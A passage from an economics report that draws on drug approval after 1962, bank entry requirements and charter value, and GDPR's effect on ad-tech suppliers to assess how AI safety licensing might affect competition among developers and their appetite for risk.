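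The cost of the law depended heavily on the rules the FDA issued afterward. The National Academies' *Determinants of National Pharmaceutical Competitive Advantage* lists rules on manufacturing in 1963, animal tests for birth defects in 1966, toxicity tests in 1968 and well-controlled trials in 1970. Officials had good reason to be cautious about approving drugs. In 1969 and 1970, Congress held hearings on FDA decisions about 38 drugs or classes of drug, and only two of them questioned a refusal to approve.

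A company first spends two to four years on laboratory and animal tests. In Phases I and II, it gives the drug to a few healthy volunteers and a limited number of patients. In Phase III, it gives the drug to many more patients to confirm that it works and to find less common side effects. By the early 1980s, according to the National Academies' *Competitive Position of the U.S. Pharmaceutical Industry*, human testing and approval took more than eight years, and companies applied for approval of only about a tenth of the drugs they tested in humans.

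These trials are a fixed cost because the number of patients depends on how small a benefit or how rare a side effect the company must detect, not on how much of the drug it will sell. The average number of people per application rose from about 1,600 in the late 1970s to 5,300 in the late 1990s (Danzon and Keuffel, 2014, *Regulation of the Pharmaceutical-Biotechnology Industry*).

Delay adds to the cost because it ties up investors' money while the patent runs out. At a return of 10.5 percent a year, a dollar spent ten years before approval has to earn back $2.71. Delay may also discourage companies from starting. *Regulatory Review Time and Pharmaceutical R&D* (2019) found one fewer drug in development for every three extra months that the FDA took to review drugs of that type. Harder science may explain some of this, since it could both slow the reviews and discourage companies.

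A small firm also bears more risk. If each drug has a one-in-ten chance of success, a company testing one drug has a 90 percent chance of having no successes, compared with 12 percent for a company testing 20.

### How many drugs did the law prevent?

From 1951 to 1962, American companies introduced an average of about 42 new drugs a year, counting only compounds that nobody had sold before. From 1963 to 1970, the average was about 16. In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate how much of this fall the 1962 amendments caused. He used data from before the law to estimate how the number of new drugs responded to demand, using measures such as prescriptions and spending on doctors. He then used that relationship to forecast how many new drugs companies would have introduced after 1962 without the law. He attributed the whole gap between the forecast and the actual number to the amendments,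 and this gap accounted for all of the fall.

The weakness of this method is that it attributes the whole drop in new drugs after 1962 to the law, even if other factors contributed. Thalidomide had made doctors and companies more cautious. Researchers may already have made the easier discoveries. Toxicology had improved, and companies might have adopted the new tests anyway to protect their reputations. The decline had also begun before the law. Introductions peaked around 1959, and Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas estimated in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that the number of new drugs per dollar of American research fell by about 10 percent a year between 1954 and 1960.

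The FDA argued that the lost drugs were mostly unimportant. In *Drug Regulation and Innovation*, Grabowski was not persuaded, partly because the agency kept changing its list of important drugs. In four assessments between 1971 and 1974, its count of important drugs introduced in 1959 ranged from 4 to 21. Peltzman had found that at most about a tenth of the new drugs introduced before 1962 were ineffective, far too few to explain the fall.

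Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas compared the United States with Britain to separate the law's effect from other causes. British companies faced the same scientific difficulties and fears after thalidomide, but Britain did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971. The table shows how many new drugs each country's industry discovered and introduced per million dollars of research spending, in 1963 prices.

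| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, research productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. After a more careful statistical analysis, Grabowski and colleagues concluded that regulation had multiplied the cost of each new American drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which was more than a third of the total increase. Other causes therefore mattered a great deal, and Peltzman had probably attributed too much to the law.

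The British comparison has its own faults. The British figures begin only two years before the American law changed, so a couple of unusual years could distort the result. Britain also introduced a safety review in 1963, and British companies that sold drugs in America had to meet the American rules. Both would make the estimate too low, because they reduced British productivity, which was supposed to show what happened without stricter regulation. The figures for the early 1970s support the economists' interpretation. After Britain began to require proof of efficacy, its productivity fell by more than half, while America's fell by a quarter.

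### Which companies stopped producing new drugs?

Doubling the cost of developing a new drug would not necessarily favour large companies, if research remained equally productive at companies of every size. In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, Grabowski and Vernon examined which companies introduced new drugs before and after the law. They measured each company's share of innovation by what its new drugs earned in their first three years on the market.

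| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Companies that introduced at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Four largest companies' share of innovation | 24% | 25% | 49% |
| Four largest companies' share of all drug sales | 27% | 24% | 26% |

The fall from 51 companies to 23 is partly due to the drop in new drugs. When an industry introduces two-thirds fewer drugs, some companies will have none even if large and small ones are affected equally. But the drop in new drugs does not explain why the four largest companies' share of innovation doubled. *Technical Change and Firm Size* (Vernon and Gusen, 1974) also found that larger drug companies were better at innovation in 1965–70, whereas earlier research had found the reverse for 1955–60.

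A count of companies selling drugs would have shown almost no effect from the approval requirements. According to the National Academies, the 20 largest companies held 80 percent of American sales in 1958 and 76 percent in 1973. Small companies survived on their older products and on drugs licensed from others. Small American companies had invented 74 percent of the drugs they began testing on people in 1963–68, but only 56 percent of those they began testing in 1975–80. A count of AI companies could likewise fail to show that some developers had stopped training their own models.

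In Britain, the number of companies introducing new drugs fell only slightly, from 48 in 1962–66 to 44 in 1967–71, and the top four companies' share of innovation fell from 63 to 43 percent. This suggests the concentration in America was not simply part of a worldwide trend, although foreign companies entering the British market may have hidden a decline among small British companies.

*Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) is the closest test of whether regulation itself caused the difference. It estimates the effect of FDA rules separately for companies with large and small research budgets, again using British productivity as the control. Smaller American companies suffered "devastating reductions" in research productivity. The largest had only moderate declines, and they gained more in sales from weaker competition than they lost from reduced research productivity, as Hviid and Olczak's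 theory predicts for a company that can survive an increase in everyone's fixed costs.

Large companies could also avoid some of the delay by selling a drug abroad while the FDA was still considering it. American law prohibited the export of unapproved drugs, so this required foreign factories, which many large companies had. In 1960–62, two-thirds of the American discoveries introduced in Britain had reached the American market first. By 1972–74, according to Grabowski and Vernon, nearly two-thirds had either reached Britain before America or not yet reached America. A large AI developer could similarly release a model first in countries with weaker rules.

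The drug studies are good evidence that a costly approval process can weaken small competitors. They are much weaker evidence about racing, because none of them measured whether the large companies tested their drugs more carefully once they had fewer rivals.

### What does a new drug cost now?

Estimates of the cost of developing an approved drug differ by a factor of about three. In 2016 DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen put it at $2.6 billion, using confidential data from ten companies. In 2020 Wouters, McKee and Luyten estimated about half that, using the public accounts of mostly smaller companies. Sertkaya and colleagues based their 2024 estimate on data from each stage of development, and in 2025 Mulcahy and colleagues at RAND combined company accounts with trial details.

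| Estimate | Drugs studied | Average cost | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiMasi and colleagues | 106 | $2.6 billion | – |
| Wouters and colleagues | 63 | $1.3 billion | About $1 billion |
| Sertkaya and colleagues | – | $0.9 billion | – |
| Mulcahy and colleagues | 38 | $1.3 billion | $0.7 billion |

The samples explain part of the difference. Small companies often develop drugs for cancer or rare diseases, which need fewer trial patients and may qualify for faster approval. A few very expensive drugs also raise the average far above the median.

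The rest depends on what counts as a cost. The company has to recover its spending on drugs that failed and pay investors for years of waiting, which makes up nearly half of the total in DiMasi's estimates. Excluding failures and the cost of waiting, Sertkaya and colleagues' average is only $173 million. A start-up with a single drug has to raise an amount closer to this lower figure, and it can do so in stages as the drug passes each test. Its investors still have to consider the higher figure, since most of the start-ups they fund will fail.

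These totals include costs that regulation did not cause. Companies would run some trials even if the law did not require them, because doctors and insurers want evidence. Trials may also become more expensive for medical reasons. Danzon and Keuffel report that the cost of clinical trials rose by nearly 12 percent a year in the 1990s without any major change in the formal requirements.

### How small companies returned

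Thousands of small firms, many of them specialists in biotechnology, have entered the drug industry since the 1980s. If the rules had kept weakening small companies as they did in the 1960s, a few large companies should now invent nearly all new drugs. *Economics of Pharmaceutical Industry* accepts that the 1962 rules favoured large firms but finds that new drugs increasingly originate in small ones. The US Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2021 that companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue accounted for more than 70 percent of the drugs in Phase III trials. Large companies had originated only about 20 percent.

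This was possible because a small company no longer had to do everything itself. It can discover a promising compound, patent it, and test it on a limited number of patients with venture capital. It then sells the drug, or the whole company, to a large firm that pays for the biggest trials and already has a sales force. The sale depends on the patent, because without one the large firm could learn what the compound was and develop it without paying. Some small companies now run the final trials themselves, but they can often get money from a larger partner, which makes further payments as the drug succeeds.

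Since 1983, Congress has given companies that develop drugs for rare diseases a tax credit for their trials, initially worth half the cost, and seven years of protection from similar drugs. A 1984 law restores part of the patent time companies lose to testing and review. In 1992 drug companies began paying fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and Congress later reduced the fees for smaller firms. The median review of a high-priority drug fell from 14.9 months in 1993 to 6.7 in 2003. Danzon and Keuffel cite a finding by the economist Mary Olson that company characteristics affected review times before the 1992 reform but not afterwards. Some of the large companies' advantage had therefore come from a slow, understaffed regulator rather than from the standard of proof.

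Drug discovery is now spread across many companies, but large companies still brought to market more than half of the new drugs approved since 2009, by the Budget Office's count, and took an even larger share of the revenue. Kettler (2001), in *Consolidation and Competition*, described large companies merging while new research firms kept appearing. The small firms also depend on the large ones as customers. In 2021 the economists Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma estimated that 5 to 7 percent of the acquisitions they studied were "killer acquisitions", in which a company bought a potential competitor's drug to stop its development.

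Approval rules can still keep competitors out late in a drug's life, when other companies want to sell generic copies. *Peltzman Revisited* examines 2017 changes that made generics easier to get approved. Significantly more manufacturers entered, and prices fell. The reform probably discouraged the invention of some new drugs, since inventors could expect more competition later, but the paper estimates that consumers gained more from lower prices than they lost from having fewer new drugs.

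### Medical devices and the cost of going first

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. A bandage may need no approval, while a new heart valve usually needs clinical evidence. Because the agency regulates many types of device and sometimes moves one to a different class, researchers can compare similar products under different rules.

In a 2017 paper on high-risk medical devices, Ariel Dora Stern found that the first company in a new category waited 34 percent longer for approval than those that followed, a difference of about seven months. Stern estimated that such a delay added at least 7 percent to the cost of bringing a device to market. The novelty of the technology explained little of the delay. Approval became considerably faster once the FDA had published guidelines on what evidence it wanted, which suggests that the regulator's own uncertainty caused part of the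 delay. Small firms were less likely to be the first in a new category.

In this case the delay falls on whoever is first, so it could also hurt an established company, although such a company can usually bear the wait better than a start-up. An AI developer with an unusual design could face the same problem if regulators had written their tests with the leading companies' models in mind.

Parker Rogers studied types of medical device that the FDA moved into a less strictly regulated class. These attracted more new companies and more inventions than similar devices whose class did not change, especially from small and inexperienced firms. The prices of procedures that used them fell. Rogers found no measurable increase in deaths and serious injuries from faulty devices, and some evidence that harm became less common.

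One possible reason is that the strictest form of federal approval protects a company from many lawsuits over its device. When the FDA moves a device to a less strict class, the company loses that protection and has more reason to prevent injuries. The result does not show that approval is useless for dangerous products, because the FDA chose which devices to move and presumably chose those it already understood and considered fairly safe.

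### Can approval attract newcomers?

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that approval requirements can create the confidence a market needs, as well as imposing costs. Patients can't judge a drug by looking at it, and even a doctor who prescribes it to dozens of people may not be able to tell whether it works. If many drugs were useless or harmful, doctors might stick to a few familiar companies or prescribe less. A regulator that keeps bad drugs off the market makes it safer to try a drug from an unfamiliar company.

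In the Cournot model used earlier, this would increase the size of the market, S, as well as the fixed cost. A $50 million rule raised fixed costs by 50 percent and removed one of five firms from a $4 billion second-tier market. All five would stay if the rule also made customers confident enough to increase the market by 35 percent, to $5.4 billion.

The evidence from 1962 does not suggest an effect of that size. Grabowski reports from Peltzman's data that the average new drug accounted for about 0.1 percent of prescriptions both before and after the law. If proof of efficacy had made doctors much more willing to try new drugs, that share should have risen. Greater confidence could still have increased total drug sales, which this comparison would miss. The 1962 law also added to a system that already checked safety, so its effects are weak evidence of what would happen to demand if there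 were no approval at all.

For AI, the benefit would depend on whether customers care about the dangers the tests cover. A hospital may trust an unknown developer more if an independent body has checked its model for reliability. It has less reason to pay extra for proof that the model cannot help a stranger build a weapon. A test for catastrophic risks could therefore impose the cost of approval without increasing demand much.

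### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

*Certified Safe* bases its licensing scheme mainly on how the United States certifies aircraft, with the FDA as a second model. A developer would need permission before training a model with more than a set amount of computation. The regulator would set requirements for the model, and the developer would propose an experiment to test each one. The developer could release the model only after it passed. The report lists the burden on American innovation as one of the five main challenges.

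Such a scheme would resemble drug approval in several ways. Much of the cost would be fixed, waiting would be hardest for a company without other products, and the regulator could make the requirements much stricter without a new law. Officials would also be blamed more for approving a model that caused a disaster than for refusing a useful one, since people would notice the disaster more readily than the useful model's absence.

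The drug evidence probably overstates what most current AI proposals would do to small developers. The stricter rules after 1962 roughly doubled the cost of developing a new drug. In the cost sheet for AI developers, testing and security made up 5 percent of the second-tier company's spending, or 13 percent with a month's delay. An approval process that delayed every model by a year would be closer to the drug case.

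The 1962 law was also mainly about proving that drugs worked, which AI safety rules do not require. The 1938 law, which required proof only of safety, may be a better comparison. Grabowski and Vernon report that the FDA took about seven months on average to review a drug under that law, and that companies were introducing more than 50 drugs a year by the end of the 1950s. So requiring proof of safety before sale did not by itself prevent the industry from being productive and having dozens of innovating companies. Such a requirement might do so for AI if "safe" meant that a general-purpose system could not be seriously misused in any way, which could be harder to prove than a drug's benefit.

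Approval requirements would burden AI developers more than drug companies in one respect, because developers modify their models frequently and replace them within months. A drug stays the same after its trials, so a company can spread the cost of the trials over many years of sales. If each significant change to a model required a new approval, the developer would have to pay repeatedly, and customers might have to wait for a dangerous flaw to be fixed. Without that requirement, the model in use could soon differ from the one that was tested.

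AI also lacks an equivalent of the small biotechnology firm that sells its drug before the most expensive trials. Discovering a drug can be fairly cheap, and a partner can pay the larger bills that come later. An AI developer has to pay for most of the computation before it has a finished model to test. Patents protect a drug for years, whereas a model that is nearly as good as the best may be worth little by the following year. Large AI companies do buy start-ups, but often for their staff. A small laboratory that could not afford approval might find such a buyer, but the sale would leave one fewer independent developer.

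## What did entry requirements and regulation do to banks?

The drug studies did not measure whether large companies became more careful once they had fewer rivals. Economists can check this in banking, because a bank that takes too much risk may fail, and governments record failures. American law has also changed the cost of opening a bank several times, so economists can study whether costly rules kept newcomers out and whether the established banks then took less risk.

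### Why did Americans almost stop opening banks?

*Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation* (Jones, Myers and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that an average of 185 new banks a year opened in the United States from 1960 to 2006, but fewer than seven a year from 2010 to 2024. *Explaining the Decline in the Number of Banks since the Great Recession* (McCord, Prescott and Sablik, 2015) found no precedent for this collapse in the previous 50 years. No new banks opened in 2012, and only one, Bank of Bird-in-Hand in Pennsylvania, opened in 2013.

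The number of American banks fell by 14 percent between 2007 and 2013. McCord and Prescott (2014), in *The Financial Crisis, the Collapse of Bank Entry*, found that banks failed or merged at about the same rate as before the financial crisis, and estimated that the drop in new bank openings accounts for about two-thirds of the decline.

Many people blamed regulation. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a large package of financial rules, in 2010. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, had already begun requiring new banks to follow their approved business plans for seven years instead of three. But the economy was also weak, and interest rates were close to zero. Low rates hurt new banks more than established ones because a new bank has no earlier loans at higher rates. It also keeps about 22 percent of its assets in federal funds, which are overnight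 loans to other banks, compared with about 4 percent at an established small bank.

Adams and Gramlich (2014), in *Where Are All the New Banks*, tried to separate these causes. They used records from about 3,100 counties between 1976 and 2013 to estimate how the chance of a new bank depended on interest rates, population, income and other local conditions. Their model also allowed that chance to shift after each major change in banking law, including the one in 2010. They could then calculate how many banks would have opened under combinations of conditions that never occurred together.

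| Economic conditions | New banks a year without the 2010 shift | With the 2010 shift |
|---|---|---|
| As in 2006 | 136 | 9 |
| As in 2013 | 34 | About 2 |

The last figure is an approximation that multiplies the two effects. The worse economy alone would have reduced new banks by 75 percent, and the 2010 shift alone by 94 percent. These add up to more than 100 percent because either cause was enough to deter most of the same founders. The shift also includes any other changes around 2010 that the model does not measure, such as investors' fear of another crisis. Adams and Gramlich therefore conclude that regulation alone could explain between 0 and 93 percent of the decline.

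They offer two reasons to doubt that regulation was the main cause. Established banks also stopped expanding into new areas, although the FDIC's longer probation did not apply to them, and banks' running costs did not jump noticeably. The second reason is fairly weak, because the cost figures leave out any bank that was too expensive to open.

Low interest rates may explain much of the initial collapse in bank openings, but they can't explain why it lasted. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 5 percent by July 2023, about its 2006 level, and the economy was growing. Yet founders opened nine banks in 2023, far fewer than 136. Adams and Gramlich's model also gives nine for the economy of 2006 with the 2010 shift, though the exact match is partly luck.

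Jones and colleagues think technology is the main reason. A bank can now serve a distant town online without building a branch there, so fewer towns have room for a new bank. In their model, which covers 1960 to 2023, investment in information technology has the largest effect of any factor. They measure regulation by the amount of capital that new banks start with and the number of pages in the *Federal Register*, where the US government publishes its rules. By one of their calculations, substantially cutting both would have added 13 new banks in 2023, but they conclude that the gain would be only five or six a year. Either number would leave the total far below 185.

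The method probably can't settle the question. Technology investment has risen for decades, so its estimated effect may include the effects of other things that rose at the same time. The *Federal Register* covers every industry, which makes it a poor measure of banking rules.

Compliance costs small banks more relative to their size. In a survey reported by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in 2016, compliance made up 8.7 percent of running costs, excluding interest, at banks with less than $100 million in assets, and 2.9 percent at banks with $1 billion to $10 billion. A burden of that size would not stop founders who expected large profits, but it could deter those who expected to barely break even, as most founders probably did after 2008.

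The effect of entry requirements is easier to see over a longer period. The Mercatus Center's *Bank Instability Concerns Asset Risk and Leverage Rather Than Size* counts 506 American banks in 1834 and 30,812 in 1921, and attributes much of the increase to lower capital requirements. The country's growth must have contributed too. By 1934, after a series of banking panics, fewer than half of the banks remained.

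### Why a valuable bank might be a careful one

*Charter value* is the future profit a bank would lose if it failed. In 1990 the economist Michael Keeley used it to explain why American banks had become riskier as they faced more competition. The argument has five steps:

1. The government insures deposits, so depositors have little reason to check what their bank does with the money.
2. The bank can make risky loans without having to pay its depositors more. Its owners keep the gains if the loans succeed, and the insurer bears most of the losses if they don't.
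3. A bank that fails loses its charter, the licence to operate, and with it all future profit. This gives the owners a reason to be careful.
4. Rules that keep out newcomers make the charter more valuable, because the bank can pay depositors less and charge borrowers more.
5. When competition increases, the charter loses value, and the owners have less reason to avoid risk.

Suppose a bank's owners have invested $5 million and expect future profit worth $12 million today. Careful lending earns them $2 million this year. Risky lending has an 80 percent chance of earning $6 million and a 20 percent chance of ruining the bank, in which case the owners lose their $5 million and the insurer loses $20 million.

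Risky lending earns the owners $3.8 million on average this year, which is $1.8 million more than careful lending. But it creates a 20 percent chance of losing the future profit, which costs them $2.4 million on average, so they choose careful lending. If competition halves the future profit to $6 million, the expected loss falls to $1.2 million, and they choose risky lending. These owners lend carefully only if their investment and the future profit add up to at least $14 million.

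Keeley tested the idea on large American bank holding companies in the 1970s and 1980s, measuring charter value by the stock market's valuation of each company relative to its assets. Companies with more valuable charters held more capital and paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests lenders considered them safer. The evidence is not conclusive, because good management could make a bank both valuable and safe.

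A regulator could respond to competition by making owners invest more of their own money. In the example, when future profit is only $6 million, raising the owners' investment from $5 million to $8 million would restore careful lending. But in 2000 Thomas Hellmann, Kevin Murdock and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that such a requirement also reduces charter value. Owners' capital costs a bank more than insured deposits do, so holding more of it lowers profit in every future year.

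If each extra $1 million of capital lowers the value of future profit by $600,000, the amount the owners have at stake rises by only $400,000. They must then add $7.5 million rather than $3 million before they prefer careful lending. If each extra $1 million lowers the value of future profit by more than $1 million, the requirement makes gambling more attractive. Hellmann and colleagues proposed combining capital requirements with a limit on the interest banks may pay depositors, so that competition for deposits could not eliminate banks' future profit.

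An AI safety rule could have a similar side effect, because compliance costs reduce the future profit of the developers that remain, while the loss of a rival increases it. In the earlier second-tier example, a rule just costly enough to drive out one developer would leave the other four with more to lose than they would have without the rule, but a rule costing $50 million would leave them with slightly less.

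### The case that competition makes banks safer

Keeley treated the riskiness of loans as the bank's choice. In 2005 John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò replied that borrowers also choose how much risk to take, and that they take more when interest rates are higher. In their account, a bank with few competitors charges higher rates, so its borrowers become riskier.

Suppose a firm borrows $100,000 and can choose between two projects. The safe one would earn $20,000 before interest. The risky one has a 60 percent chance of earning $30,000 before interest, and otherwise the firm goes bankrupt and leaves the bank with the loss. At 4 percent interest, the firm keeps $16,000 from the safe project and an average of $15,600 from the risky one, so it chooses the safe project. At 8 percent, the figures are $12,000 and $13,200, so it chooses the risky one. A bank would not want this firm to switch, but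 it might still earn more overall by charging all its customers 8 percent.

David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo combined the two arguments in 2010. A higher interest rate makes borrowers riskier, but it also brings in more money from those who repay, which helps cover the losses from those who don't. In their model, the chance of bank failure can first fall and then rise as the number of banks grows. Adding competitors to a market with very few makes banks safer, because cheaper loans make borrowers safer. Once there are many banks, further competition leaves each with too little income to cover its losses.

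Real banking systems do not clearly follow this pattern. Calef (2019), in *Systemic Banking Crises*, studied 69 countries from 1995 to 2014 and found that stability did not steadily rise or fall with concentration, or follow a U shape. In 2016 Diana Zigraiova and Tomas Havranek combined 598 estimates from 31 studies and found almost no average effect of competition on stability. An average near zero could mean that competition has little effect anywhere, or that it makes banks safer in some markets and riskier in others.

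### What happened when a town reached 6,000 people

Much of this evidence is hard to interpret because competition and risk can have a common cause. *Once Upon a Time in the Banking Sector* (Liberty Street Economics, 2019) points out that a booming town attracts new banks and also encourages more lending. Ideally, researchers would raise the cost of opening a bank in randomly chosen towns and compare them with the others. A nineteenth-century American law did something close to that. *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability* (Carlson, Correia and Luck, 2022) uses it to study how established banks behaved when newcomers faced higher costs.

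From 1864 the federal government required founders of national banks to invest a minimum amount of their own money. The minimum was $50,000 in a town of up to 6,000 people, $100,000 in a larger town and $200,000 in a city of more than 50,000. It depended on the latest census, so it could double on the day the government published new population figures. Existing banks did not have to add capital. More than two-thirds of new banks opened with exactly the minimum, which suggests that many founders would have preferred to invest less.

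The population of Charlotte, North Carolina, rose from 4,473 in the 1870 census to 7,094 in the 1880 census. A founder therefore needed $50,000 to open a national bank there in the 1870s and $100,000 in the 1880s, while existing banks could continue as before. This was a barrier to entry under both Stigler's and Bain's definitions, because only new banks had to meet the higher requirement.

Carlson and colleagues collected the yearly balance sheets of every national bank from 1867 to 1904. They studied about 1,700 towns that started with fewer than 6,000 people and already had a national bank. Of these, 285 passed 6,000 in the census of 1870, 1880 or 1890. The researchers focused on towns close to that threshold, because a town of 6,100 should differ little from one of 5,900 except in the cost of opening a bank. The two groups did have similar railway connections, numbers of banks and past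 growth in lending, and the population counts showed no sign of manipulation.

The period also suits the question because the country had no central bank, deposit insurance or expectation of bailouts. Each national bank could have only one office, so competition was local.

| Ten years after the census | Difference in towns just above 6,000 people | Average for all the towns |
|---|---|---|
| New national banks per town | 0.21–0.27 fewer | 0.21 |
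| Growth in existing banks' loans | 12–15 percentage points lower | 27% |
| Owners' capital as a share of assets | 4–5 percentage points higher | 36% |
| Chance that an existing bank failed | 5–8 percentage points lower | 3–4% |

The higher requirement prevented about one new bank for every four towns. That is a large effect, because more than 95 percent of the towns had only one or two national banks. Founders could have opened banks under state law instead, often with lower requirements, but Carlson and colleagues found no clear increase in state banks.

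Where entry was easier, existing banks lent more and relied more on borrowed money. They were more likely to hold property seized from borrowers who defaulted, though the evidence for this is weaker. They also failed more often. A bank just below the line, where entry was easier, had more than a 5 percent chance of failing within ten years, while a bank just above it had almost no chance of failing.

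This supports Keeley over Boyd and De Nicolò, who would expect more failures in the protected towns. According to Sylla (1969), many bankers of the period used local near-monopolies to charge high interest rates and restrict lending. Their borrowers may well have taken more risk as a result, but if so, the banks' own caution outweighed it.

Existing banks also slowed their lending immediately after the census, before any competitor could have arrived. Lending slowed at least as much in towns where no new bank opened during the decade. Carlson and colleagues suggest that bankers had been lending heavily to discourage newcomers and could stop once the law did so. The threat of entry therefore affected how much risk banks took, even where the number of banks stayed the same.

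This is the closest thing to a clean test of the entry effect. It resembles the earlier thought experiment of a government fee with no required safety work, except that only newcomers paid. Existing banks faced no new safety duty, so a conduct effect can't explain their greater caution.

The safety came with lower farm output. Ten years later, counties containing the protected towns produced about $13 to $18 less per person, compared with an average of roughly $60. The evidence for manufacturing was mixed.

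Calef, Chzhen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comment on “The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability”*, reran the analysis and reproduced nearly all of the published numbers. Most results held up under their checks, but some were fragile. When they removed the highest and lowest 1 percent of values, most of the estimates for loan growth lost statistical significance. Adding two economic measures weakened the estimates of entry, partly because it left fewer towns to compare.

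The result on failures also depends on few cases. In one version, Carlson and colleagues used about 1,100 observations of banks near the line, which would include only about 33 failures at the average failure rate of 3 percent. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size, which grew from 5 to about 8 percentage points between the 2019 draft and the published paper.

Higher profits could also explain the lower failure rate. A bank with few competitors earns more on each loan, so it can survive losses that would ruin a less profitable bank, even if it is no more careful. The larger share of owners' capital suggests that caution played a part, but the study can't show how much it mattered.

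### Banks too big to fail

Keeley assumes that a failed bank loses its future profit, but the government may not let a very large bank fail. In 1984 American regulators rescued Continental Illinois, one of the country's largest banks, and protected even its uninsured depositors. The Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, then told Congress that the government would not let the eleven largest banks fail. Maureen O'Hara and Wayne Shaw found in 1990 that shares in the banks that the public believed were protected rose by an average of 1.3 percent after the news.

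A bank whose lenders expect a rescue can borrow cheaply even if its business is risky, much as it can with insured deposits. Its owners may also expect to keep part of the bank. In the earlier example, the owners had $5 million invested and $12 million in future profit. They lent carefully because this put $17 million at stake, more than the $14 million needed to deter them from gambling. If they expected a rescue to preserve half of the future profit, they would have only $11 million at stake and would gamble. Reducing the number of banks could therefore make each remaining bank's charter more valuable and still make those banks riskier, because the government would find it harder to let any of them fail.

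Rescues can also make the problem worse. In October 2008 the US Treasury announced it would invest $125 billion in nine large banks. During the same crisis, JPMorgan Chase bought Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual, and Wells Fargo bought Wachovia, so some banks that were already too important to fail became larger.

Governments have since tried to make rescues less likely. The largest banks must hold more capital and prepare "living wills", plans for closing the bank without public money. These measures may have helped. In 2014 the US Government Accountability Office found that large banks had borrowed more cheaply than small ones during the crisis, but this advantage had since shrunk or reversed. The Mercatus Center argues that a bank's stability depends on how much it borrows and how risky its assets are, rather than on its size. If so, a few large banks could be safe, provided the government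 made them hold enough capital and refused to rescue their owners.

### Which of these mechanisms apply to AI developers?

AI developers have no insured deposits. Their investors lose money if they fail and so have a reason to watch them. But a catastrophe caused by an AI model would mostly hurt people outside the company and its investors, and a company can't pay more in damages than it has. The public would bear the remaining losses, as the deposit insurer does when a bank fails.

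Charter value could therefore restrain an AI developer as it does a bank, because a company that expects large profits for many years has a strong reason to avoid an accident that would close it. But a careful bank usually keeps its future profit, whereas a careful AI developer might lose it to a faster rival. If careful lending in the example also carried a 20 percent chance of losing the future profit to a competitor, the owners would face the same risk to that profit with either option. Its size would no longer affect their decision, and they would gamble. Charter value makes a developer cautious only if the developer is more likely to lose the market through an accident than through a delay. This is more likely to be true of a developer with a long lead than of one of three close competitors.

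The nineteenth-century evidence is limited in a similar way. Most of the towns had one or two banks, and the higher capital requirement protected those banks from new competitors. A safety rule that removed second-tier AI developers would still leave the leaders competing with each other. It would also cost the leaders money, whereas the capital requirement cost the existing banks nothing. But if the threat of new rivals makes the leaders hurry, a rule that made entry harder could slow them down even if no developer left.

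A profitable bank can also survive bad loans that would ruin a poorer one. An AI developer can spend its profits on more testing, but they won't undo the release of a dangerous model. So if high profits explain much of the drop in bank failures, the banking result overstates how much having fewer developers would improve AI safety.

Boyd and De Nicolò's mechanism probably matters little for AI. A business that pays more for an AI model has less money left, but it doesn't usually owe the developer a debt it could escape by going bankrupt.

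The prospect of a rescue may carry over more directly from banks to AI developers. Anthropic has committed to so much future spending that many of its suppliers would suffer if it collapsed, and a government might also want to preserve a company whose models it relied on. Investors who expected such help would finance riskier growth. The effect on safety would be greater if the government also shielded the company from paying for an accident, or hesitated to switch off a dangerous model because hospitals, banks and public agencies depended on it. A regulator's threat to suspend a developer would be harder to believe if customers had only two or three to choose from, rather than ten comparable ones.

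Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes applying the banking regulators' approach to AI. A "systemically important" tier of laboratories would face stricter requirements based on their overall size and reach, while small and open-source developers would avoid heavy compliance duties. Safeguards would also tighten when the industry's capabilities were advancing quickly, as banks may have to hold more capital during a lending boom. Most of the cost would fall on the companies best able to pay it. But an official list of laboratories too important to fail could convince investors that the government would rescue them, as the news about the eleven banks did in 1984.

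## What happened under data protection law and safety rules in other industries?

Banks need a licence and new drugs need approval, but most AI developers, like the makers of websites and apps, can release a product without a regulator's permission. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is therefore the nearest digital precedent for AI safety rules. It limits how firms collect, share and use personal data, and often requires them to get consent first. It covers any firm that targets people in the EU, wherever the firm is based, and fines can reach 4 percent of a firm's worldwide revenue. The EU passed it in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018. Large and small firms faced the same deadline, so researchers could look for a sudden change after it.

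### Websites kept their biggest suppliers

Websites use outside suppliers to sell advertising, count visitors and host videos. These suppliers often receive personal data, so each one adds to the website's legal risk. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) used software to visit more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018. The software appeared to be a user in France and recorded which suppliers each website contacted. The researchers measured concentration by adding up the squares of the suppliers' market shares, which gives an index from near 0 to 10,000 (a monopoly).

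| | Just before enforcement | One week later | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers per website | 14.5 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Concentration, all suppliers | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| Advertising suppliers per website | 4.4 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Concentration, advertising | 348 | 436 | 367 |

Concentration rose by 17 percent in a week because websites mostly dropped smaller suppliers. When a website dropped either Google's advertising service or a competing one, it kept Google's 99 percent of the time. Google and Facebook lost customers too, but their share of the shrunken market grew. Among all the other suppliers, concentration fell by 6 percent.

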